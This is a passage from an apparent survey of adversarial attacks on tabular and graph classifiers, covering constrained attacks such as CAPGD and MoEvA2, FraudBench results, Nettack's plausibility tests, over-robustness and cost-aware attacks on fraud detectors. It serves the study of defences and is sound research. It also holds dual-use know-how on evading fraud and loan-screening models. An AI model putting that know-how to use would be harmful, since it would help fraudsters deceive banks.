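$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y\,f(x+\delta) < 0,\quad g_j(x+\delta) \le b_j \;\text{ for every rule } j.$$

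Here the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the sign of $f$ gives the predicted class. A rule that total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt becomes two inequalities, one in each direction.

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) keeps the row valid throughout the attack. It groups columns that depend on each other into families and chooses one representative column for each. At every step, the attacker finds the column with the largest gradient. If that column belongs to a family, he changes the representative and recalculates the rest of the family. In the loan example, the amount could be the representative, and the instalment and the ratio of loan to income would be recalculated from it. If the result is too far from the original row, he halves the step until the change fits the budget.

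The method needs families and update rules for each new kind of data. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) counts it among the attacks that handle the widest range of rules. In Chernikova and Oprea's experiments on botnet traffic, adding 12 network connections was enough to make a neural network classify malicious traffic as harmless.

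Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, wanted a method that needs only a list of rules. Their first attack, C-PGD, subtracts a penalty for each violation from the loss that PGD maximises:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\;\; \ell\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x+\delta,\, \omega).$$

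$\Omega$ is the set of rules and $h$ is the model's score. For a rule that two quantities must be equal, the penalty is the difference between them, so an instalment of 300 euros that should be 332.14 incurs a penalty of 32.14 if the columns are in euros. For a rule that one quantity may not exceed another, the penalty is the excess, so an applicant with 12 open accounts but 10 accounts in total incurs a penalty of 2. The attack can handle only some rules with penalties and repairs violations of the others directly.

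With a penalty, the attack can accept a small rule violation if doing so improves the loss enough. A row that fools the model convincingly but breaks a rule by a few cents may score better than a valid row, even though it is invalid.

Their second attack, MoEvA2, needs the model's scores but no gradients. It starts with many copies of the original, valid row, then combines and randomly alters them over many generations. It tries to reduce three quantities at once: the model's score for the class the attacker wants to escape, the distance from the original row, and the total penalty. One row beats another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one, so a nearly valid row can survive long enough for a later change to make it valid.

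Simonetto and colleagues tested both attacks on rejected applications from Lending Club, a US loan marketplace. The table gives their results against a neural network, as a share of the 4,000 applications they attacked.

| Attack | Found a valid row within budget | Fooled the model, rules ignored | Did both with one row |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| PGD, then a solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
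| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |

All four rows used the same rules, network and budget. Someone who tried only the first two attacks would conclude that the rules gave complete protection.

MoEvA2 succeeded on every row of the botnet traffic, where C-PGD always failed. It did less well against random forests, which combine many decision trees, succeeding on 41.51% of the loan applications and 5.41% of the botnet rows. The rules were only part of the reason, because even when altered rows that broke the rules counted, MoEvA2 fooled the forest on just 7.62% of the botnet rows.

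Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding rules as a defence. The developer adds columns that are complicated functions of the existing ones, so the attacker has more relations to satisfy. They found this as effective as retraining the model on valid adversarial examples, but on the loan data, MoEvA2 still succeeded 85.20% of the time after retraining.

### Repairing every step

MoEvA2 is slow, and in 2024 Simonetto and colleagues returned to gradient-based attacks. Their attack, CAPGD, keeps C-PGD's penalty and also repairs the row after every step. Where a rule defines one column in terms of others, CAPGD recalculates that column. If a step changes the loan amount, it recalculates the instalment before computing the next gradient. CAPGD also halves its step size when progress stalls, carries some of its previous movement into the next step, and starts from both the original row and a random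 point nearby.

On Lending Club data, one network correctly classified 68.3% of the rejected loans before any attack. C-PGD left that figure unchanged, while CAPGD reduced it to 0.2%. Across all the tests, CAPGD succeeded on every row where C-PGD or LowProFool had succeeded, and on another 6,597 rows where both had failed.

MoEvA2 still found valid attacks on 953 rows that CAPGD missed, while CAPGD found them on 477 rows that MoEvA2 missed. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combined the two as the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which tries CAPGD first and runs MoEvA2 only on the rows where CAPGD fails. CAA was up to five times faster than running MoEvA2 on every row.

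The table shows accuracy before and after CAA for five neural architectures designed for tabular data. The researchers attacked only the class that matters most in each dataset, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans, and counted an invalid row as a failed attack.

| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.6% → 8.9% | 94.4% → 10.8% | 92.5% → 49.5% | 93.3% → 58.0% | 93.4% → 11.0% |
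| Lending Club loans | 69.5% → 7.9% | 68.3% → 0.0% | 67.0% → 2.4% | 66.4% → 53.6% | 67.4% → 0.4% |
| Botnet traffic | 95.3% → 95.3% | 97.8% → 94.0% | 95.1% → 40.8% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 96.1% → 0.0% |
| Intensive-care patients | 75.5% → 45.9% | 77.5% → 60.9% | 72.3% → 50.3% | 77.6% → 63.8% | 79.7% → 5.3% |

The number of rules doesn't explain these results. The botnet data have 360 relations between columns, by far the most, and TabTransformer and STG lost no accuracy there, but TabNet got every row wrong. The patient data have only 30 simple relations, yet all five networks were more accurate under attack there than on the loans.

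Some of the robustness on botnet traffic came from stopping the search early. CAA normally runs MoEvA2 for 100 generations. With 200, the accuracy of RLN and VIME fell below 40%, and with 1,000 it fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG remained robust. CAPGD had no effect on any of the five models, so MoEvA2, the slower search, caused all the loss of accuracy on this dataset.

### One attack under different rules

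These studies mostly compare different attacks under one set of rules. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) instead kept the model, the attack and the budget fixed and changed only how the attack dealt with the rules.

They used four public datasets, three of which concern fraud: real card payments (0.17% fraudulent), online payments from the IEEE-CIS competition (3.5%) and the Sparkov set of simulated card payments (0.6%). The fourth contains Lending Club loans, 20% of which defaulted. They sampled 10% of each dataset, trained on 60% of the sample and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

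The main attack was the CAPGD search with ten steps and a budget of 0.1, which for a numerical column means a tenth of its standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues compared four protocols:

- Attack without any rules.
- Run the same attack and discard invalid rows afterwards.
- Repair certain rules after each step. On Lending Club this meant recalculating the instalment, and on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov restoring valid categories.
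- Repair the same rules and freeze the columns that an attacker could not change, such as credit-bureau records.

CAPGD is designed to enforce feasibility rules, but it enforced none in the first two protocols, so those results don't show how it performs when used as intended.

The table shows the PR-AUC of an undefended neural network under attack. In brackets is the average number of rows, over three runs, that obeyed all the rules and whose prediction changed. This number is the same whether or not the researchers discard the invalid rows afterwards.

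| Dataset | No attack | No rules in the attack | Rules repaired | Rules repaired, columns frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |
| Card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 (0) | not tested | not tested |

On Lending Club, an auditor who discarded invalid rows would be left with about four successful attacks, although the same search could produce thousands of valid ones. The PR-AUC after discarding was 0.306, almost the same as without an attack, so the model looked safe, but only because the attack had ignored the feasibility rules.

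The card payments served as a control. Their columns are anonymised combinations of the original ones, so nobody can write meaningful rules for them, and discarding invalid rows changed nothing.

### Columns the model relies on

Freezing columns raised the number of valid attacks on Lending Club from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. The attack changed about the same number of predictions, but a larger share of the resulting rows were valid. When the attack repaired only the instalment, 73.2% of the rows with a changed prediction were valid, which implies about 2,829 such rows in total. With the columns frozen, all 2,832.3 were valid.

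Freezing columns therefore gave the attacker almost no additional changed predictions, but it kept the attack from breaking other rules. An attack that repairs only the instalment can still give an applicant more open accounts than total accounts. If both columns come from the credit bureau and the attack cannot change them, that rule holds automatically.

It also did not hinder the attacker, because the columns he could still change were enough to fool the model. A borrower chooses the amount and term of the loan and reports his own income. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on such columns.

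On IEEE-CIS, repairing the rules produced 93.7 valid attacks out of about 198 changed predictions. Requiring valid categories alone had barely protected the network, but freezing columns reduced the total to 4.3, and the PR-AUC recovered from 0.079 to 0.412, close to the 0.433 without an attack. On this dataset, the network seems to rely mostly on columns that Zeng and colleagues assumed a fraudster could not alter.

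Rules seem to have helped on Sparkov, where repairing categories raised the PR-AUC from 0.005 to 0.440, though the attack budget probably explains much of the gain. The attacker can change a one-hot column by at most 0.1, and the repair always undoes a change that small, so the attacker cannot change a category at all. A real fraudster can often choose another kind of shop.

### Defences in FraudBench

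Zeng and colleagues tested adversarial training, a simple input check, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of the neural network, boosted trees and logistic regression. The table gives PR-AUC under attack. The attack repaired rule violations and froze columns on every dataset except the card payments, where it had no rules.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Input check | Ensemble |
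|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets with rules. On Lending Club it raised the score slightly above the 0.308 that the undefended network reached without an attack, but 0.308 is a weak score, since random guessing would get about 0.20. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested with the same kind of attack, so an attack designed against this defence might do more damage.

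The input check clips any number more than three standard deviations from the mean, so an attack that moves each number by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely triggers it. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the check made matters worse.

The ensemble did best on the card payments, but the four results in that row are hard to distinguish. A fifth of a 10% sample is about 5,700 payments, only about ten of them fraudulent, and the undefended score had a standard deviation of 0.262 across runs. Zeng and colleagues treat the ensemble as a comparison between models rather than a defence of the neural network.

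### How far this settles the dispute

Sheatsley and colleagues were right that an ordinary attack on a table produces mostly invalid rows. The later experiments show that this alone is poor evidence of safety, since a search that accounts for the rules can often find valid ones. In three separate experiments on Lending Club, some neural networks failed almost completely against such a search.

Feasibility rules may still protect some models. CaFA succeeded less often as its rules improved, and two networks on the botnet data withstood even the longest search. But in both cases, the search may have missed valid attacks. An exact method could rule out this possibility for boosted trees. The mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues already finds the smallest change that fools a tree ensemble. Researchers could add linear rules between columns as constraints, although the running time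 might be prohibitive.

FraudBench leaves largely open whether feasibility rules protect boosted trees, although Zeng and colleagues included them because they are common in fraud detection. CAPGD needs gradients, so they attacked the trees with Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores, and didn't build the rules into it. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first and the trees last when invalid rows counted, and the order reversed when they didn't. In a partial test, HopSkipJump, which uses only predicted labels, cut the trees' PR-AUC on card payments to 0.002, compared with 0.774 under Square Attack.

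The counts also need careful interpretation, because a changed prediction may be a defaulting loan that now passes or a good loan that the model now flags, and only the former helps a dishonest borrower. If the researchers attacked the whole Lending Club test set of about 26,800 loans, the 2,832.3 valid attacks come to roughly one loan in ten. Zeng and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, treated payments as unrelated rows with no time order, and set no monetary budget for the attacker. They also didn't run CAA or MoEvA2, which might have found more valid attacks.

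The protection on IEEE-CIS depends on freezing the right columns. Zeng and colleagues call their list conservative, and the meaning of many columns is not public. If a column records how long an account has existed or how often it has paid, a fraudster can change it by opening an account early and using it normally for a few months, without hacking the bank.

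## What counts as a small change to a graph or a row?

Anyone can check a budget of 8/255 on an image by looking at the result. If the image looks the same, the change is hidden and the original label is still correct. Nobody can inspect a graph with thousands of nodes this way. A table row has the opposite problem, because a clerk can read every altered value. Researchers have tried to limit changes by counting edges, preserving graph statistics, comparing nodes with their neighbours, measuring distances between rows, and assigning a cost to the attack. Most of these limits help keep an attack hidden or affordable, but few ensure that the correct label stays the same.

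### Counting edges

Most attacks on graph structure limit the number of edges that the attacker may add or remove. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, still use such a budget, but their analysis also shows that edges are an uneven unit. They estimate how much a new link between a target $u$ and another node $v$ disturbs the target as

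$$LN(u,v) = \frac{DIS(u,v)}{\sqrt{(|\mathcal{N}_u|+1)(|\mathcal{N}_v|+1)}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{N}_u|$ is the number of the target's neighbours plus one for the target itself, and $DIS$ measures how dissimilar the model's outputs for the two nodes are. Suppose $|\mathcal{N}_u|$ is 3 and the attacker can choose between two equally dissimilar nodes, one with $|\mathcal{N}_v| = 3$ and one with $|\mathcal{N}_v| = 24$. The fraction multiplies the dissimilarity by 0.25 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Adding either link uses one edge of the budget, but linking to the first node disturbs the target 2.5 times as much.

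A budget for the whole graph also lets the attacker make as many of the allowed changes as he likes to a single node. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Cora, where a budget of 5% of the 5,278 edges allows 263 changes.

Nettack's budget, the target's degree plus two, rules this out, but it still lets the attacker delete every edge the target has and link it to two nodes it wasn't connected to.

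### Preserving the degree distribution

Zügner and colleagues suspected that counting changes was not enough, so they added two tests that an attacked graph has to pass. The first compares node degrees before and after the attack. In many networks, the share of nodes with degree $d$ falls roughly in proportion to $d^{-\alpha}$, which is called a power law. They estimate the exponent from the set $\mathcal{D}$ of all degrees that are at least $d_{\min}$:

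$$\alpha \approx 1 + |\mathcal{D}|\left[\sum_{d_i \in \mathcal{D}} \log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}.$$

They fit one power law to the clean graph's degrees $\mathcal{D}_0$, one to the attacked graph's degrees $\mathcal{D}'$, and one to both sets together. The test statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\left[\,l(\mathcal{D}_0) + l(\mathcal{D}') - l(\mathcal{D}_0 \cup \mathcal{D}')\,\right],$$

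where $l$ is the log-likelihood, a number that is higher when the power law fits the degrees better. If a single exponent fits both graphs as well as two separate ones, $\Lambda$ is zero. Nettack may make a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004. (In the paper's formula for $l$, the last term has a plus sign where a power law needs a minus.)

An attacked graph can stay within this limit because it shares nearly all its edges with the original, which means $\Lambda$ starts at zero and grows slowly. The same test would be very strict on independent samples, rejecting two sets of degrees drawn from the same power law 95% of the time.

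The effect of adding a link also depends on the size of the graph. In a star where one hub has three neighbours with no other links, the degrees are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and with $d_{\min} = 1$ the exponent is 2.03. Adding a link between two of the outer nodes changes the degrees to 3, 2, 2 and 1 and the exponent to 1.76, which puts $\Lambda$ far above the limit. The same link in a graph of 2,810 nodes would barely change the exponent. In Zügner and colleagues' experiments, the attack still succeeded when its changes had to pass the test. Without the test, the degree distribution moved further and further from the original.

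Gosch and colleagues describe a way to pass the test with $\Lambda$ at exactly zero. An attacker picks one edge between two nodes of class A, $i$ and $j$, and another between two nodes of class B, $u$ and $v$, and replaces them with edges from $i$ to $v$ and from $u$ to $j$. Every node keeps its degree, but both new edges connect different classes. Repeating this swap can turn a graph in which most edges stay within a class into one in which most edges connect different classes.

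The swap also preserves degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree, if the attacker chooses edges so that $i$ has the same degree as $u$, and $j$ the same degree as $v$. A test could preserve another property, such as the number of cycles in a payment graph, but its designers would again need a reason to think that the property is tied to the labels.

### Words that appear together

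Nettack can also change features, and the second test covers those. In the citation networks, a node's features record which words appear in a paper's abstract. Removing a word is always allowed, since it creates no new combination of words. Before adding word $i$ to a paper that contains the words $S_u$, the attacker calculates

$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}.$$

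Here $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ appear together in some paper and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the number of different words that $j$ appears with. The attacker may add the word only if $p$ is more than half the highest value any word could reach for that paper.

Suppose an abstract contains "Bayesian", which has appeared with 4 other words, and "method", which has appeared with 20. The highest possible score is (1/4 + 1/20)/2 = 0.15, so the limit is half that, 0.075. A word that has appeared only with "Bayesian" scores 0.125 and passes, while a word that has appeared only with "method" scores 0.025 and fails, because appearing with "method" counts for less when so many words do.

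The test made the changes on Cora-ML more plausible. For papers on neural networks, the words that Nettack changed most often included "probabilistic", "probability" and "Bayesian", which all occurred at least 25 times in that class already. Without the test, they included "david", which never occurred there. But Cora-ML also has a class for probabilistic models, and a neural-network paper that gains the words "probabilistic" and "Bayesian" looks natural partly because it has moved towards that class.

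### Comparing a node with its neighbours

In a graph injection attack, the attacker invents the new nodes' features, and these may not resemble anything around them. Gosch and colleagues describe a test that Chen and colleagues proposed for such attacks in 2022. It measures the homophily of a single node by comparing its features $X_u$ with the weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u = \cos\left(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\,X_j,\; X_u\right).$$

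The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a node and its two neighbours all have the features (1, 0), and all nodes have equal weight. The neighbours' features add up to (2, 0), so $h_u$ is 1. If the attacker links the node to an injected one with features (−1, 2), the sum becomes (1, 2) and $h_u$ falls to 0.45.

Chen and colleagues found that injection attacks produced a tail of homophily values that the clean graph did not have. An attacker can avoid producing this tail by limiting how much each node's homophily changes. Checking for this tail is much less useful against attacks that rewire existing nodes, which barely changed the distribution.

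Gosch and colleagues explain how a rewiring attack can stay within such a limit. Where the features of two classes overlap, some nodes of class B have features typical of class A. If the attacker links the node in the example to a B node with features (0.9, 0.1), the sum is (2.9, 0.1) and $h_u$ stays above 0.99. The features still match, but the node now has a neighbour from the other class.

### When the correct answer changes too

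Gosch and colleagues use cases like this to raise a deeper objection, that a model may be right to change its prediction after an attack on a graph. A node's neighbours are part of the evidence about its class, so an attacker who replaces them may change which class is the better answer. By contrast, if a photograph still shows a cat after an attack, a model that no longer answers "cat" has made a mistake.

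This is hard to check on real graphs, so Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from known rules, using a contextual stochastic block model. The model assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability and draws the node's features from a normal distribution centred on a point for that class. It then joins each pair of nodes with probability $p$ if their classes match and a lower probability $q$ if they don't.

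Someone who knows these rules can work out which class is more probable for any node, and no classifier can be more accurate than one that always picks it. Gosch and colleagues use this optimal classifier as their referee. If $\phi$ is the evidence from the features, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of neighbours in each class, the log-odds for class A are roughly

$$\phi + (n_A - n_B)\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

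The formula leaves out the small amount of evidence from missing edges.

Suppose a node's features give log-odds of 1.0 for class A, and edges within a class are three times as likely as edges between classes, so each neighbour shifts the log-odds towards its own class by log 3, or 1.10. With one A neighbour, the node has log-odds of 2.10, or an 89% probability of class A. If the attacker adds one B neighbour, the log-odds fall to 1.0 and the probability to 73%. A is still the more likely class, so a GNN that switches to B has made a mistake.

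After a second B neighbour, the log-odds are −0.10, and the optimal classifier also predicts B. Most attack papers would count a GNN's switch to B as a success for the attacker, even though B is now the best available prediction. They would count a GNN that still predicts A as robust, but Gosch and colleagues call it over-robust, because the evidence should have changed its prediction.

Deleting the A neighbour and adding one B neighbour has the same effect as adding two B neighbours. Gosch and colleagues prove that, on these graphs, no other kind of edge change alters the optimal answer in fewer steps. Nettack's budget for a node with one neighbour is three changes, one more than the two needed to alter the optimal answer here.

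They generated ten graphs of 1,000 nodes for each setting and added 1,000 test nodes to each graph, one at a time. The settings differed in $K$, the distance between the two classes' feature centres, measured in standard deviations. The average node had about as many neighbours of its own class and of the other class as a node in Cora, and each neighbour counted for about 1.44. The table shows the optimal classifier's accuracy with and without the edges, and the share of nodes for which its answer changes when the attacker uses the whole budget to add links to the other class.

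| $K$ | Accuracy, features only | Accuracy, features and edges | One edge | Two edges | Budget equal to degree | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 31.2% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2.0 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3.0 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

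Where the edges carry most of the information, Nettack's budget is large enough to change the correct answer for practically every node. Nettack's successes may still be genuine errors by the GNN, which could have switched classes after the first edge change, when the original class was still the better answer. Gosch and colleagues found many such errors within the same budgets. But a test at the full budget doesn't show whether the GNN switched before or after the correct answer changed.

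### Robustness past the point of change

To find out how much of a model's measured robustness is over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues calculate

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

$R(f)$ is the average number of edge changes that the model $f$ withstands, as a share of the node's degree. $R(f,g)$ counts only the changes that do not alter the optimal classifier $g$'s answer. If a model withstands changes equal to 100% of a node's degree, but the correct answer flips after 70%, then $R^{\text{over}}$ is the remaining 30%.

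All six GNN types in the experiment were over-robust. With $K = 0.5$ and a budget $B$ equal to the target node's degree, a GCN's over-robustness was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the $B$ nodes whose features most resemble its own. It was 11.4% under Nettack, which finds more of the model's real errors.

The usual measure of robustness gives a perfect score to an ordinary neural network that ignores edges, because no change to the edges can alter its predictions. But at $K = 0.1$, 43% of that score under the weak attack came from changes that should have altered the prediction, so the measure counts some errors as robustness.

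Over-robustness fell when Gosch and colleagues combined the GNNs with label propagation, which spreads the known labels of the training nodes along the edges. For the GCN, it dropped from 30.3% to 20.9% with no loss of accuracy. The usual measure still ranked models correctly when the attack was strong, but weak attacks could change the ranking considerably.

They also prove that, for a newly added node, a model can be as accurate as possible and have neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. This follows almost directly from using the optimal classifier as the reference, since a model that always agrees with it can't make either kind of mistake. That explains the result despite its apparent conflict with the loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes on images. The result doesn't establish whether ordinary GNNs can learn such a model.

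On real graphs, the evidence is indirect because there is no optimal classifier to compare against. On Cora-ML, the GCN kept its prediction for half of the nodes with a single neighbour even after each gained more than ten edges to nodes of the same wrong class. By comparison, in the synthetic graphs where edges affected the correct class, that class changed, on average, after at most as many edge changes as the node had neighbours. Gosch and colleagues therefore suspect that the GCN is over-robust on the nodes with the most stable predictions and vulnerable on those with the least stable ones.

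The objection also depends on what the label means. In the synthetic graphs, a coin toss assigns each node's class and the edges are then generated from it, so an attacker who adds edges changes the most probable class but not the assigned one. Similarly, a fraudulent account remains fraudulent no matter whom its owner pays. If a fraudster's new links would mislead even the optimal classifier, the fraud still succeeds, even though the GNN did no worse than that classifier would have.

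For tables, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, drop the requirement that the true label stay the same. They argue that an attack is a threat if the attacker can carry it out, afford it and get what he wants.

### Distances between rows

Standardising the columns stops an income in euros from outweighing an age in years in the distance between two rows. But it also treats a change of one standard deviation in income as equal to one in age, even though an attacker may find one easier to make and a bank clerk may find one more suspicious.

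Small changes are even harder to define for categorical features. With one-hot coding, every switch between categories covers the same distance, whether an applicant changes his marital status or his preferred day for an appointment. Kireev and colleagues ask whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is perceptible, and whether it matters if it is. A fraudster who raises a payment from 200 to 2,000 dollars makes a very visible change, but he still succeeds if the detector lets it through.

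*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* keeps the idea of an unnoticeable change but splits it into seven properties. Three of them (immutability, feasibility and interdependency) largely match the rules on mutability, valid values and relations between columns. The paper gives formulas for the other four:

- Proximity is the ordinary distance between the original and the altered row.
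- Sparsity is the number of altered columns.
- Sensitivity adds up the changes after dividing each by its column's standard deviation, $\sum_i |x^{\text{adv}}_i - x_i| / s_i$, so that a change counts for more in a column whose values vary little.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{(x^{\text{adv}} - x)\,V^{-1}(x^{\text{adv}} - x)^{\top}}$, where $V$ records how the columns vary together.

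The last formula gives larger values to changes that go against the usual pattern in the data. Suppose a table has two standardised columns, loan amount and monthly instalment, with a correlation of 0.9. An attack that raises both by one standard deviation has a deviation of 1.03. An attack that raises the amount and lowers the instalment, each by one standard deviation, has the same ordinary distance but a deviation of 4.47.

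The properties can conflict. An attack that changes only the loan amount, by the same ordinary distance of 1.41, is sparser because it alters one column instead of two, but its deviation is 3.24, three times that of raising both columns together. The formula also measures only the change, not where the row ends up, so a small step from an already unusual row may produce one that stands out even though the deviation is low.

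The paper compared five attacks by these measures and found a trade-off between how well an attack is hidden and how often it succeeds. It doesn't combine the properties into a single number, so an attacker or auditor still has to decide which ones matter. LowProFool's weights reflect one such choice, which assumes that an expert looks hardest at the columns most closely related to the label.

### Pricing an attack

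Kireev and colleagues replace distance with money. The attacker looks for a row $x'$ that the classifier $F$ gets wrong and that he can afford:

$$F(x') \ne y \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i) \le \varepsilon.$$

Each column has its own cost function $c_i$, so switching phones can cost a different amount from switching banks, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. According to Kireev and colleagues, early work on attacks also used costs, but researchers largely replaced them with mathematical distances once images became the main subject.

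A fixed budget still treats every attack as equally valuable. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some margin $\tau$:

$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x,x') \ge \tau.$$

Suppose a fraudster can get any payment past a detector by using a different type of stolen card, which costs him 20 euros. He would lose 5 euros on a payment of 15 euros and make 480 on a payment of 500. A cost budget of 10 euros rules out both attacks, and a budget of 30 allows both. The utility limit with a margin of zero allows only the attack on the 500-euro payment.

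The same calculation can include the risk of being noticed. If the bank has a 10% chance of stopping the 500-euro payment, the fraudster's expected gain falls by 50 euros, so the attack may still be profitable even if it is perfectly visible.

To find such attacks, Kireev and colleagues change one column at a time, each time choosing the change that moves the model's score the most per unit of cost. They tested this search on logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network for tables. The attacks it found cost 1.8 times as much as the cheapest possible attack on average, but at least half cost the same as the cheapest or only slightly more. The table shows the success rate averaged over the three models, counting only rows that the model had classified correctly. One dataset contains the IEEE-CIS online payments, and in the other the attacker tries to pass off a Twitter bot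 as a human user.

| Limit on the attacker | Online payments | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost budget ($10 for payments, $1,000 for bots) | 45.3% | 80.2% |
| Higher cost budget ($30 for payments, $10,000 for bots) | 56.6% | 85.4% |
| Must at least break even | 56.2% | 21.6% |
| None | 68.2% | 87.0% |

The choice of limit matters a lot for the Twitter bots. An attacker who can spend $1,000 per account can disguise four bots out of five, but the disguise usually costs more than the bot is worth. Requiring the attacker to break even matters much less for the payments, where an average successful attack earned roughly $10 to $125, depending on the model.

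In the payments data, the attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device type, yet succeeded against TabNet on nearly every row. FraudBench, which used the same source of data, found that attacks barely harmed its neural network when certain columns were off limits. The two studies used different models and different lists of columns. FraudBench's distance budget was probably also too small to switch a category, whereas Kireev and colleagues' attacker pays to make such switches.

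The prices are estimates, and some of the study's other assumptions favor the attacker. Kireev and colleagues chose columns that don't depend on each other where they could and treated the rest as independent, so the attacks didn't have to obey the rules between columns that protect some models. For a third dataset, which contains home-loan applications, they assumed that the attacker could change 28 of the 33 columns.

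A defender also has to choose a budget, but knows the attacker's costs less well than the attacker does. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound on those costs is enough, since a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. But on the home loans, adversarial training with the same cost budget for every row did little against attackers who cared about profit, and in some settings it raised their profit. Training with a budget that grew with the value of the loan protected better against these attackers and also helped against attackers with a fixed budget.

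## Can fraud detectors be evaded under realistic limits?

In simulations, attackers who see only whether a payment goes through can evade some fraud detectors, though others are much harder to evade. There is little evidence from live systems. In the one published test here, a production system accepted 6 of 44 altered transactions. On graphs, the most damaging attacks assume a gang that can add many links at once or a launderer who knows the bank's model.

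### What a fraudster controls, sees and gains

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, split the features of a card payment into three groups:

$$x = \langle x_c, x_k, x_u \rangle.$$

The fraudster controls the features $x_c$, such as the payment amount. He knows $x_k$ but cannot change it, such as the card's brand. He neither knows nor controls $x_u$, which the bank computes from earlier payments with the same card or at the same shop terminal.

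Suppose the last five payments on a stolen card average 50 euros. A payment of 500 euros would be ten times that average, but it would hardly stand out on a card with an average of 400. A thief who has only cloned the card knows how much he is about to spend but not how that compares with the owner's habits.

A fraudster cannot practise against the detector without committing fraud, and he may lose the use of a card if the bank refuses a payment. With a limited number of cards, he has to choose between trying new payment patterns and repeating one that works. A pattern that works today may also fail once the bank retrains its model.

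A fraudster can choose any amount and shop, as long as the payment makes him money. He doesn't need to start from a particular payment and stay close to it. Lunghi and colleagues count every accepted payment as one success, so their experiments treat a payment of 5 euros the same as one of 500.

How much control a fraudster has over links in a graph depends on what the links represent. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, point out that a fraudster can invent a fake account's profile but has little control over its place in a social network, because other users decide whether to accept its requests. In a payment network, a fraudster can usually create a link by sending money, without the recipient's consent.

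### Rare frauds, late labels and manual review

Lunghi and colleagues balanced their datasets, so half the payments were fraudulent. On real card payments, their neural network had a recall of 90% and a precision of 97%, so it flagged about 2.8% of the genuine payments. If 170 of 100,000 payments were fraudulent, about the rate in the card data that FraudBench used, the network would catch 153 frauds and raise about 2,800 false alarms.

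A bank that could not check that many flags would raise its threshold and miss more frauds, even without an attack. The success rates that Lunghi and colleagues report therefore apply to a stricter detector than many banks could run.

Investigators see only the payments that the system ranks as most suspicious. If they can check 200 a day, a fraudster's payment escapes review by ranking 201st or lower, however odd it would look to a person. For this reason, Lunghi and colleagues don't require the attack to be inconspicuous.

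Banks often learn about a fraud only when the customer complains. Until then, the payment looks genuine in the data, so the bank can't train its model to recognise the new pattern. The delay also makes it harder for the fraudster to learn, because he can't tell from an accepted payment whether the bank will block the card the next day. In Lunghi and colleagues' simulation, the attacker gets a reliable answer at once and the detector never changes.

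### Loan applications and a production system

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony used the public German Credit dataset of 1,000 applications and treated the 300 rejected ones as fraudulent. They trained boosted trees to recognise these, then ran three existing query attacks on the 82 test applications that the model had correctly rejected.

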